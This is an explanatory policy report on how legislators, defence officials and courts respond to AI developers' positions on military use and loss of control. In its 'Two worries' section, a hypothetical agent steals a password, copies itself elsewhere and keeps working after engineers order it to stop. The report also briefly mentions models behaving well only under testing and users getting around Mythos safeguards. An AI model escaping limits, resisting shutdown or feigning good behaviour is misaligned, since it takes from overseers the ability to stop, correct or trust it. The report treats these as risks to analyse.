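# How policymakers respond to AI developers' public statements on military use and loss of control

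## Speakers, audiences and terms

Since the late 2010s, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have taken public positions on military use and loss of control. Their positions on military use state which uses they will sell their models for and which they will refuse. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Policymakers have responded with contract terms, bills, presidential orders and court filings, but sometimes they have not responded.

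The companies, or developers, include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, xAI (Grok) and the French firm Mistral. A policymaker is anyone who can shape a public decision: a legislator, minister, regulator, defence official or senior adviser. Some developers also sell to the people they are trying to persuade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff. (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, and official papers now carry both.)

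### The forms a statement takes

A developer's usage policy is its published rules for how customers may use its models. It covers customers in general, and the developer can rewrite it or make exceptions. The Congressional Research Service noted that Anthropic, in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, was reportedly willing to adapt its policy for the military but kept two prohibitions.

A contract binds both sides and a court can enforce it, but the public rarely sees the text. Contracts give red lines, the uses that a developer says it will not permit, legal force against a government customer. The Pentagon has also used contracts to push back. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that clause, a model must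 be available for every purpose the law allows, even those the vendor's usage policy prohibits.

Chief executives also publish essays and open statements. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's two red lines, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and explained the reasons for each. Such a statement can explain a position at greater length than a contract would, but it usually creates no enforceable duty by itself. Testimony to a legislature differs because legislators choose the questions and, in the United States, knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

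System cards are technical documents that developers release with new models, with test results on what the model can do and how it fails. A warning in a system card is more likely than one in an essay to include a measurement, though the developer has usually run or commissioned the tests itself. Open letters, by contrast, tend to be short and general so that people who disagree about many things can all sign them.

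Former staff who speak out may know things that outsiders do not, but they may also have grievances or be bound by confidentiality agreements. They do not speak for the company, so a legislator who quotes a former researcher's warning as "what the industry admits" misattributes it.

### The audiences and their powers

Defence ministries are buyers, so they can choose suppliers, set terms, and decline or end contracts. The Pentagon also has a stronger measure, the supply chain risk designation, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Hegseth ordered that designation for Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its red lines.

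President Trump explained the government's reasoning as a buyer that June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He argued that military authority runs through a chain of command that answers to elected leaders, and that soldiers need to know their tools will work when they need them. He therefore told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which a mission depends. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with this policy. Amodei conceded part of the argument, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it may pick the contractors it prefers. The disagreement is over whether a supplier may exclude two uses from the product it sells.

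The need for legislation can slow a defence ministry's plans without quite stopping them. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, but Vincent (2026) explained in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new unified combatant command needs authorization in statute. The officials in charge planned to confer with Congress by the end of December. They added that, without legislation, the secretary could delegate the authorities he already had.

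Legislatures make laws and control public spending. In the United States, Congress usually legislates on defence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Congress could write the Pentagon's internal rules into law, require more notifications or withhold funds for particular uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability.

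Courts review whether officials acted within the law, not whether they acted wisely. A US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Regulators enforce existing rules, which often don't cover military AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems built or used exclusively for military purposes.

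### Two worries and where they meet

A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no human taking part in the decision. Suppose an armed drone uses a model to pick out enemy vehicles, and it fires on a school bus because the model mistook the bus for a troop carrier. This is a potentially lethal error, but it doesn't involve a model resisting anyone. The Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, written in 2012, listed causes of failure of roughly this kind, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attack, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

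Suppose a developer tells a software agent, a model that can run programs and take actions by itself, to repair code on one server and stay there. The agent finds a password, copies itself to a machine elsewhere and keeps working after engineers order it to stop. No weapon is involved, and the agent may be doing very competent work. The episode is a warning sign if the engineers can shut the agent down within the hour, and loss of control if they cannot.

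Officials also use "control" in other senses. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy has hijacked the weapon. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed", which is close to what AI researchers want. But the memorandum also treats the vendor as a possible threat to control, and a commander could see a developer that keeps the power to switch off a misbehaving model as such a threat.

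Worries about military use and loss of control overlap in the claim that today's models are too unreliable to trust without a human. Amodei made that claim about weapons. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that current frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. Someone worried about loss of control would want much the same safeguard, with a person able to see what the system is doing and stop it.

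The overlap between concerns about reliability and loss of control is limited. Amodei's reliability argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes, and he offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. Loss of control could get worse over the same period, since a more capable model would also be better at getting around the people in charge of it. Trials can estimate how often a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but they are less informative about a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance has little to do with either worry, because it concerns what a working system would do to civil liberties.

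### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own rules on these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon, in its terms, is one that can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the more familiar vocabulary of loops:

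- With a human in the loop, the weapon is semi-autonomous and engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles work this way.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can choose and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon does both without further intervention. This is full autonomy.

The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, while Amodei's red line covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and it is unclear whether that includes supervised weapons. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed how little agreement there is on what "autonomous weapons" means.

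The central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people read it that way. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person must judge the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then "operate autonomously". For example, a commander might send a drone to attack armoured vehicles on a stretch of road for two hours, and the drone might find and destroy one without further human approval. That could satisfy the directive if the weapon had passed its reviews and the commander had followed the law of war. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

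The directive does impose procedural requirements. Developers of a weapon must test it realistically, against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more operator input. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at materiel. For bases and crewed ships, the exemption covers defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", where a person could hardly approve each shot in time.

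In a 2018 paper, the US government defended the undefined term "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. It has also argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive's 2023 revision as a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity dating from 2012. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive binds only the Defense Department and leaves out the CIA.

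The directive excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so it probably does not cover most of the intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations that Amodei listed among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute over that red line was, as far as the public record shows, about a future use.

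Officials describe current practice as stricter than the directive requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It also revealed a targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The department could therefore relax its practice considerably without violating its own directive.

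Practice can also fall short of policy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said the requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is tiny, and some projects were at an early stage. The responsible-AI principles come from a 2021 memo, which carries less weight than a directive and still less than a statute.

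The text may have changed already or may change soon. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department does not appear to have announced a new version by early December. It must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

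### Attention, belief, stated position, decision

A statement can affect a policymaker at four stages of reception: attention, belief, stated position and decision. For example, a senator's staff might put a developer's warning in her briefing folder. If she reads it and asks about it, the warning has her attention. If she comes to think the danger is real, or more urgent than she had supposed, it has affected her belief. When she says so in a hearing, it has affected her stated position, and when she votes differently or puts a clause into a bill, it has affected a decision.

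Each stage requires different evidence. Hearing transcripts and meeting records show attention, while speeches and votes show positions and decisions. Belief is the hardest to establish because politicians can feign or hide alarm, and surveys and interviews only partly solve this problem. The stages also don't always follow from one another. A senator may fully accept a warning and still vote with her party, and another may vote for a safety bill because a colleague gave him something in return.

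A statement can also have a large effect that the developer did not want. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's red lines by excluding the company. A measure of influence that counts only agreement would miss such cases.

### Why sequence is not cause

Suppose a developer issues a warning in February and a committee approves a bill in June. The warning caused the bill only if, without it, the committee would have acted differently or at another time. Nobody can observe what the committee would have done without the warning, and other events in those months could also have influenced it. Incidents frighten people, elections change what legislators want to be seen doing, public opinion shifts, and rival companies and advocacy groups lobby.

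Legislation that follows a developer's public stand may have earlier origins, as the Senate's 2026 text on military AI shows. In February and March the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over autonomous weapons. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft NDAA that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The phrase about human judgment had been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012, and members of both parties had sought the nuclear ban in 2023.

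Liang attributed the Senate's interest to unease over the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. The punishment of Anthropic was one episode in that account, along with the "any lawful use" order in January and the presidential memorandum in June. If Liang is right, senators were reacting to the Pentagon's actions, and Anthropic's arguments may have mattered mainly because they provoked those actions. The dispute could also have affected the timing of legislation more than its content, by getting existing ideas into a bill that year.

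The committee added new text with detailed requirements for supervision and for ways to intervene or shut a system down, and it proposed a repository of failures and near misses. These additions are a better place to look for a developer's influence than the inherited phrases, although finding it would still take evidence of where the drafters got them. The House committee finished its own version on 5 June, after the same public dispute, and left far more to the Pentagon's discretion. Exposure to the dispute therefore cannot by itself explain why the two versions differ so much.

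## Theory: when an interested company is believable

A developer usually knows more about its models than any official does, and it has money at stake in what the official decides. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, mostly without AI in mind. Their work can help a policymaker judge how far to believe a speaker with different interests, but not whether a particular warning is true.

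### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, whether it is true or false. A chief executive's essay on the dangers of AI comes close, since the author usually faces no penalty for exaggerating.

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. When the two want different things, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer their preferences, the more informative the messages can be.

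A simple numerical version, from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024), shows why. Let the risk from a new model be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. The policymaker wants a response equal to the risk, while the developer wants one higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

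If b is 0.1 and the policymaker takes the developer at its word, a developer that finds a risk of 0.5 will report 0.6, because it wants a response of 0.6. A policymaker who expects this will subtract 0.1, which gives the developer a reason to report 0.7, and so on. The policymaker therefore can't learn the exact risk from the number the developer reports.

Vaguer messages can survive. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at c. On hearing "low", the policymaker picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2. On hearing "high", she picks the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. The developer will use the words honestly only if, at a risk of exactly c, it doesn't mind which response it gets. Its preferred response there, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two on offer:

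c + b = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

When b is 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the policymaker responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A developer that finds a risk of 0.2 would like a response of 0.3, but it can only get 0.15 or 0.65. Because 0.65 is much too high, the developer truthfully says "low". Both sides gain, and the policymaker's expected squared error is about 63 per cent lower than if it had heard nothing.

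Three believable messages require b to be below 1/12, or about 0.083. As b rises towards 0.25, the line moves down to 0. At 0.25 and above, the developer's statements can't convey any information.

*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) solves the mirror case, in which the developer wants weaker rules. If it wants a response 0.1 below the risk, the line between "low" and "high" moves up to 1/2 + 2b, or 0.7. "Low" then covers 0 to 0.7 and produces a response of 0.35, while "high" covers 0.7 to 1 and produces 0.85. An alarm should therefore move a policymaker further when it comes from a company that dislikes regulation than from one that favours it. Reassurance should be more precise, and move a policymaker further, when it comes from a company known to want strict rules.

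The policymaker has to know which way the developer is biased, and this can differ from one rule to the next. A White House order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. A developer could want governments to take loss of control more seriously and still want a shorter wait before its own releases.

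Communication can fail even when b is small. If the policymaker ignores everything developers say, they have no reason to say anything informative, which gives her no reason to start listening. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible. An official who has decided that all industry warnings are marketing may be in this position.

A developer that wants the strictest response regardless of the risk cannot be believed about how large the risk is, but it might be believable about which of two risks is larger. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison. A developer that wants more attention to AI risk in general could likewise be believable when it says cyber attacks are a greater risk than biological weapons, as long as it doesn't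 also sell cyber defence. Wolitzky doubts how robust this result is, because even a slight preference for one option could determine what the speaker says.

The numerical example also assumes that the developer knows the risk, but in practice developers choose which tests to run. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015) studies a sender that must spend resources to get information, and finds that a sender who wants large responses can be more precise when recommending a large one. This reverses the pattern in the example, so policymakers shouldn't rely too heavily on the rule that alarm from a pro-regulation company is vague.

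Some statements are more than cheap talk because listeners can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. Under verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie. A system card falls somewhere between the two. Outsiders with access to the model can rerun a published test, but they may never learn of tests the developer left out.

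### Costly signals

Talk also becomes more believable when it would be too costly for an insincere speaker. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI using four mechanisms that Quek had set out for states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid or recover it.

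| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publish a threshold at which it will stop training |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Build a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Over time, with no refund | Hold back a finished model, or submit to regular audits |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset them | Invest in models whose workings people can follow, which may later sell better |

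A cost is informative only if a cynical company would refuse to pay it. Suppose a reputation for caution would bring a developer $300 million in new business. Even a cynical developer would give up a $200 million contract to earn that reputation, so giving it up would prove little. If the reputation were worth only $50 million, a cynical developer would keep the contract.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two red lines was at first a case of tied hands, because Amodei had defended them in public and would have lost face by giving way. Once the Pentagon excluded the company, the refusal became an installment cost, because Anthropic loses business for as long as the exclusion lasts. The June presidential memorandum on ending contracts then made holding a red line financially riskier for other developers. Chatham House reported that some policy experts regard the memorandum as a response to the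 dispute. A red line announced now is stronger evidence of a developer's sincerity than one announced when developers could expect to keep their contracts.

Anthropic may not have foreseen how much it would lose, so the loss doesn't measure how much it was willing to lose at the outset. Refusing at a loss is also evidence about the company's preferences, not about weapons. Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong about how reliable the models are.

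Delayed releases are harder to classify. The CSET brief treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up revenue it might have earned by going first. (Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that its kinder treatment of Anthropic had enraged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.) But a company may also hold back a model because it isn't finished or costs too much to run, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason applies.

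*The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected companies access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It gave up sales to the general public but gained publicity and closer ties with important customers, so withholding the model looks more like a reducible cost. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also raised the concern that the episode could concentrate power over AI.

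When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Toner called it a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her argument that a fixed delay matters less than whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Her test is sensible, but a policymaker would find it much harder to apply than a date, because somebody has to judge what was reasonable. A short pause may also be so easy to bear that a cynical company would accept it.

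### The dropped pause pledge

A published threshold binds a developer if breaking the promise would hurt it more than keeping it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If safeguards fell behind, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the commitment as covering deployment too.

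Theory gave reasons to doubt that such a pledge would last. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined governments' promises not to misuse powerful AI and identified two problems that also apply to companies. One is a "power shift", in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the promiser could gain later. The other is a "type shift", in which the people in charge, or their aims, may change. They also noted that an audience may not want to punish a broken promise that benefits it. Anthropic's investors, for example, could profit if the company kept training.

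*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) reports a related result about states in a crisis. Public promises work better than spending money if the audience can punish bluffing enough to prevent it. Otherwise, spending works better. By analogy, where nobody can punish a developer much for changing its mind, policymakers should give more weight to money it has already spent than to its promises.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

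The company's full case is stronger than that remark suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but it found the political climate hostile to regulation. Finally, it said that one company alone might be unable to build some safeguards for more capable models, citing a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against model theft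 "currently not possible".

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic makes a narrower promise. It will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Both conditions depend on how Anthropic judges its rivals. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic can therefore release itself from the promise. It issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

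Anthropic faced little visible penalty for dropping the pledge. Critics attacked the company, but it later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Nobody can know what the valuation would have been if Anthropic had kept the pledge.

The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, which were among the safeguards it activated in May 2025. The company says it met those requirements at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have required a pause, as one would expect if the penalty for changing the policy was smaller than the likely losses from a pause.

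Insincerity alone is a poor explanation, because Anthropic kept its red lines in the same month, at considerable cost to its business. Keeping them mainly put government business at risk, while a long pause could have made the company lose its place among the leading developers. The red lines were also easier for others to check. The Pentagon could see at once whether Anthropic had given way, but outsiders could do little to find out whether a model had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself found ambiguous.

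A policymaker could reasonably take a voluntary pause pledge as evidence of what a company intends at the time, and expect the pledge to weaken as the stakes rise. A legal duty would be harder to escape because the company could not repeal it. Laws in California and New York already require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and both Anthropic and GovAI trace those laws partly to voluntary policies like this one.

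### Subsidy or capture

A developer can also influence policy without being believed, by helping people who already agree with it. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that a member of Congress cares about more issues than her staff can work on, and that lobbyists offer free labour in the form of research, draft text and political intelligence. Their help lets her make progress on an issue with less of her office's time. It is useful only if she wants progress in that direction, so a lobbyist who offers it to an opponent is wasting effort.

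Suppose a senator who already fears loss of control would need 300 staff hours to write a bill on testing, but her office has only 100 to spare. If a developer's staff supply definitions and draft clauses, the work falls to 100 hours and she introduces the bill, though her beliefs haven't changed. A colleague who thinks the danger is science fiction would have no use for the same help.

If this account is right, developers affect decisions without changing anyone's beliefs. They should mostly meet legislators who have already spoken up on the issue, and few legislators should switch sides afterwards. The rules should pursue aims their sponsors already held, with more technical detail than the sponsors' offices could have produced alone.

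Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the regulated companies at the public's expense. George Stigler gave the classic economic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries want favours that only the state can grant, such as barriers to new competitors, and politicians want the votes and money that industries can supply. On this account, a developer seeking such favours would court whoever controls the rule, regardless of their past views. Committee chairs and agency heads, including some who had been hostile, would listen and move towards the company's position.

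The resulting rules should cost the company less than its rivals. A licence costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but would bankrupt a start-up that had raised $20 million. Standards that copy what the company already does would also fit, as would a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) describes how rules that serve private interests can win public support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the bans shut down their legal competition. In AI, the Baptists would be campaigners and academics who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers who expect to gain from the rules. Legislators with sincere worries would listen too, because the campaigners and academics appeal to them.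 This account predicts rules with a demanding public purpose and detailed provisions that suit large developers, such as a testing requirement that lets each company judge its own results. A company can be both bootlegger and Baptist if its own staff believe the warnings.

Some critics of AI developers expect nearly the opposite outcome. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct an argument common in the press that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, and draws attention away from present harms such as privacy violations. That would produce weak rules rather than expensive licences. If both strict and weak rules count as evidence of capture, the accusation can't be disproved, so anyone who makes it should say beforehand which clauses would count against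 it.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society groups with no such commercial interest signed a well-known statement on extinction risk alongside executives. This is good evidence that the worry extends beyond industry, but weaker evidence about influence, because it doesn't show whom legislators consulted when they wrote a bill. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

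Anthropic's recommendations for the industry provide a small test of its credibility. It wants third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and to try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. That does not fit well with a plan to keep start-ups out, though it would bind Anthropic's closest competitors. The company also says it cannot guarantee that it would meet the most demanding recommendations if it acted alone. A firm writing rules around its existing practices would probably have chosen easier ones. Still, Anthropic would benefit if everyone had to comply, because rivals could no longer pull ahead by ignoring rules that it followed.

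### Warnings against one's own product

People often find a warning about a product more convincing when it comes from the company that makes it, because they reason that no firm would call its own product dangerous unless it believed so. In terms of the cheap-talk example, this assumes that the developer wants a weaker response than the risk deserves. If the developer expects to profit from a stronger response, its warning is a vaguer message than its reassurance would be.

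A developer may profit from the publicity its warnings bring, because a model that is too dangerous to release also sounds very capable, and customers pay for capability. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described Anthropic's safety policy as a "veneer of safety" that the company had used to market itself. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. But their point concerns the industry as a whole, and one developer could still use warnings to win business from another.

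A company's warning might also raise its rivals' costs by prompting rules that are harder for them to meet. Direct evidence of such motives is rare, but a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman revealed evidence of a similar one. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, reproduced in Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a small language model that anyone could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email shows that an apparently generous act can have a competitive purpose, and that outsiders may not find out for years. It doesn't show that OpenAI's safety warnings had such a purpose, because it is about giving software away.

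Third, a company that has asked for regulation can blame legislators for failing to provide it if a model later causes a disaster. The company risks especially little by asking when it expects no law to pass.

A company that issued warnings only for publicity would be taking a considerable risk, because warnings invite regulation and frighten customers. After Anthropic publicized the hacking ability of its Mythos models, the US government restricted the company's models, which caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The government reportedly acted because unauthorized people had gained access to restricted models and users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones. The warning was therefore not the immediate cause, though it may have made officials quicker to treat those failures as serious.

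A company's warning about its own product is some evidence of sincerity, because the warning could hurt its business. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic is weaker evidence, since any harm is spread across the industry while the speaker gets the credit for candour. The evidence is stronger when a developer names its own model, publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, or gives up sales. But a sincere warning may still be wrong, because people who have staked their careers on building very powerful AI may overestimate how powerful it is.

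## Published policies on military use, 2018 to 2026

A published ban constrains a developer only if outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it, which depends largely on the wording. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta once published bans on weapons or on military work in general. Between January 2024 and February 2025, each company dropped its ban, narrowed it or made exceptions. By 2026 the debate had shifted to the clauses of Pentagon contracts, most of which are secret.

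### Google's 2018 principles

Google wrote its AI Principles after staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership. Dozens resigned the following month.

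In June 2018, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose broke international law and human rights principles. Google said it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

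Whether Google's weapons clause applied depended on a technology's principal purpose. The clause plainly covered a missile's targeting software, but software that labels objects in drone footage is harder to classify, since an analyst could use it to find a target or a lost hiker. A general-purpose chatbot is not principally a weapons technology, so Google could arguably have sold one to the Pentagon without changing the principles. Under the principles, staff were also supposed to consider whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or building custom ones, a distinction that remained after Google dropped the pledge.

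The data firm Palantir took over the Maven work after Google let its contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

### Four retreats in thirteen months

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewritten policy still barred users from harming others and from developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI had not announced the change. A spokesperson said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and later added that it wanted to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

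OpenAI's old policy barred all military use, even help with procurement paperwork, while the new one barred only certain uses. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new policy left room to support military operations that did not involve developing weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy stressed compliance with the law over safety, although much of warfare is lawful. The old ban may have restricted less than it appeared to, since OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

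In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons stayed in place. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain banned. It lists the factors the company considers before making an exception, including the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and the degree of democratic oversight over it.

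That page is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. Three weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the department was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, and the only weapons he ruled out were fully autonomous ones. The page may still permit this work, because it gives foreign intelligence as one example of what a tailored contract could allow and leaves the rest to Anthropic's judgment. But a reader who relied on it would have had a poor idea of what military customers were doing with Claude.

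Meta's case differs because anyone can download its Llama models. Its acceptable use policy prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, as NDTV reported in November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Meta also opened Llama to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Mobile World Live. Clegg (2024) explained Meta's decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, arguing that China and other competitors were racing to build open models and that democracies would be better off if the world standardized on American ones. His examples included aircraft maintenance documents and a project at Scale AI that used Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

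Clegg said that countries using AI for national security are responsible for using it lawfully and ethically. Meta could hardly have taken on that responsibility itself, because it cannot monitor or switch off a model running in a customer's own data centre.

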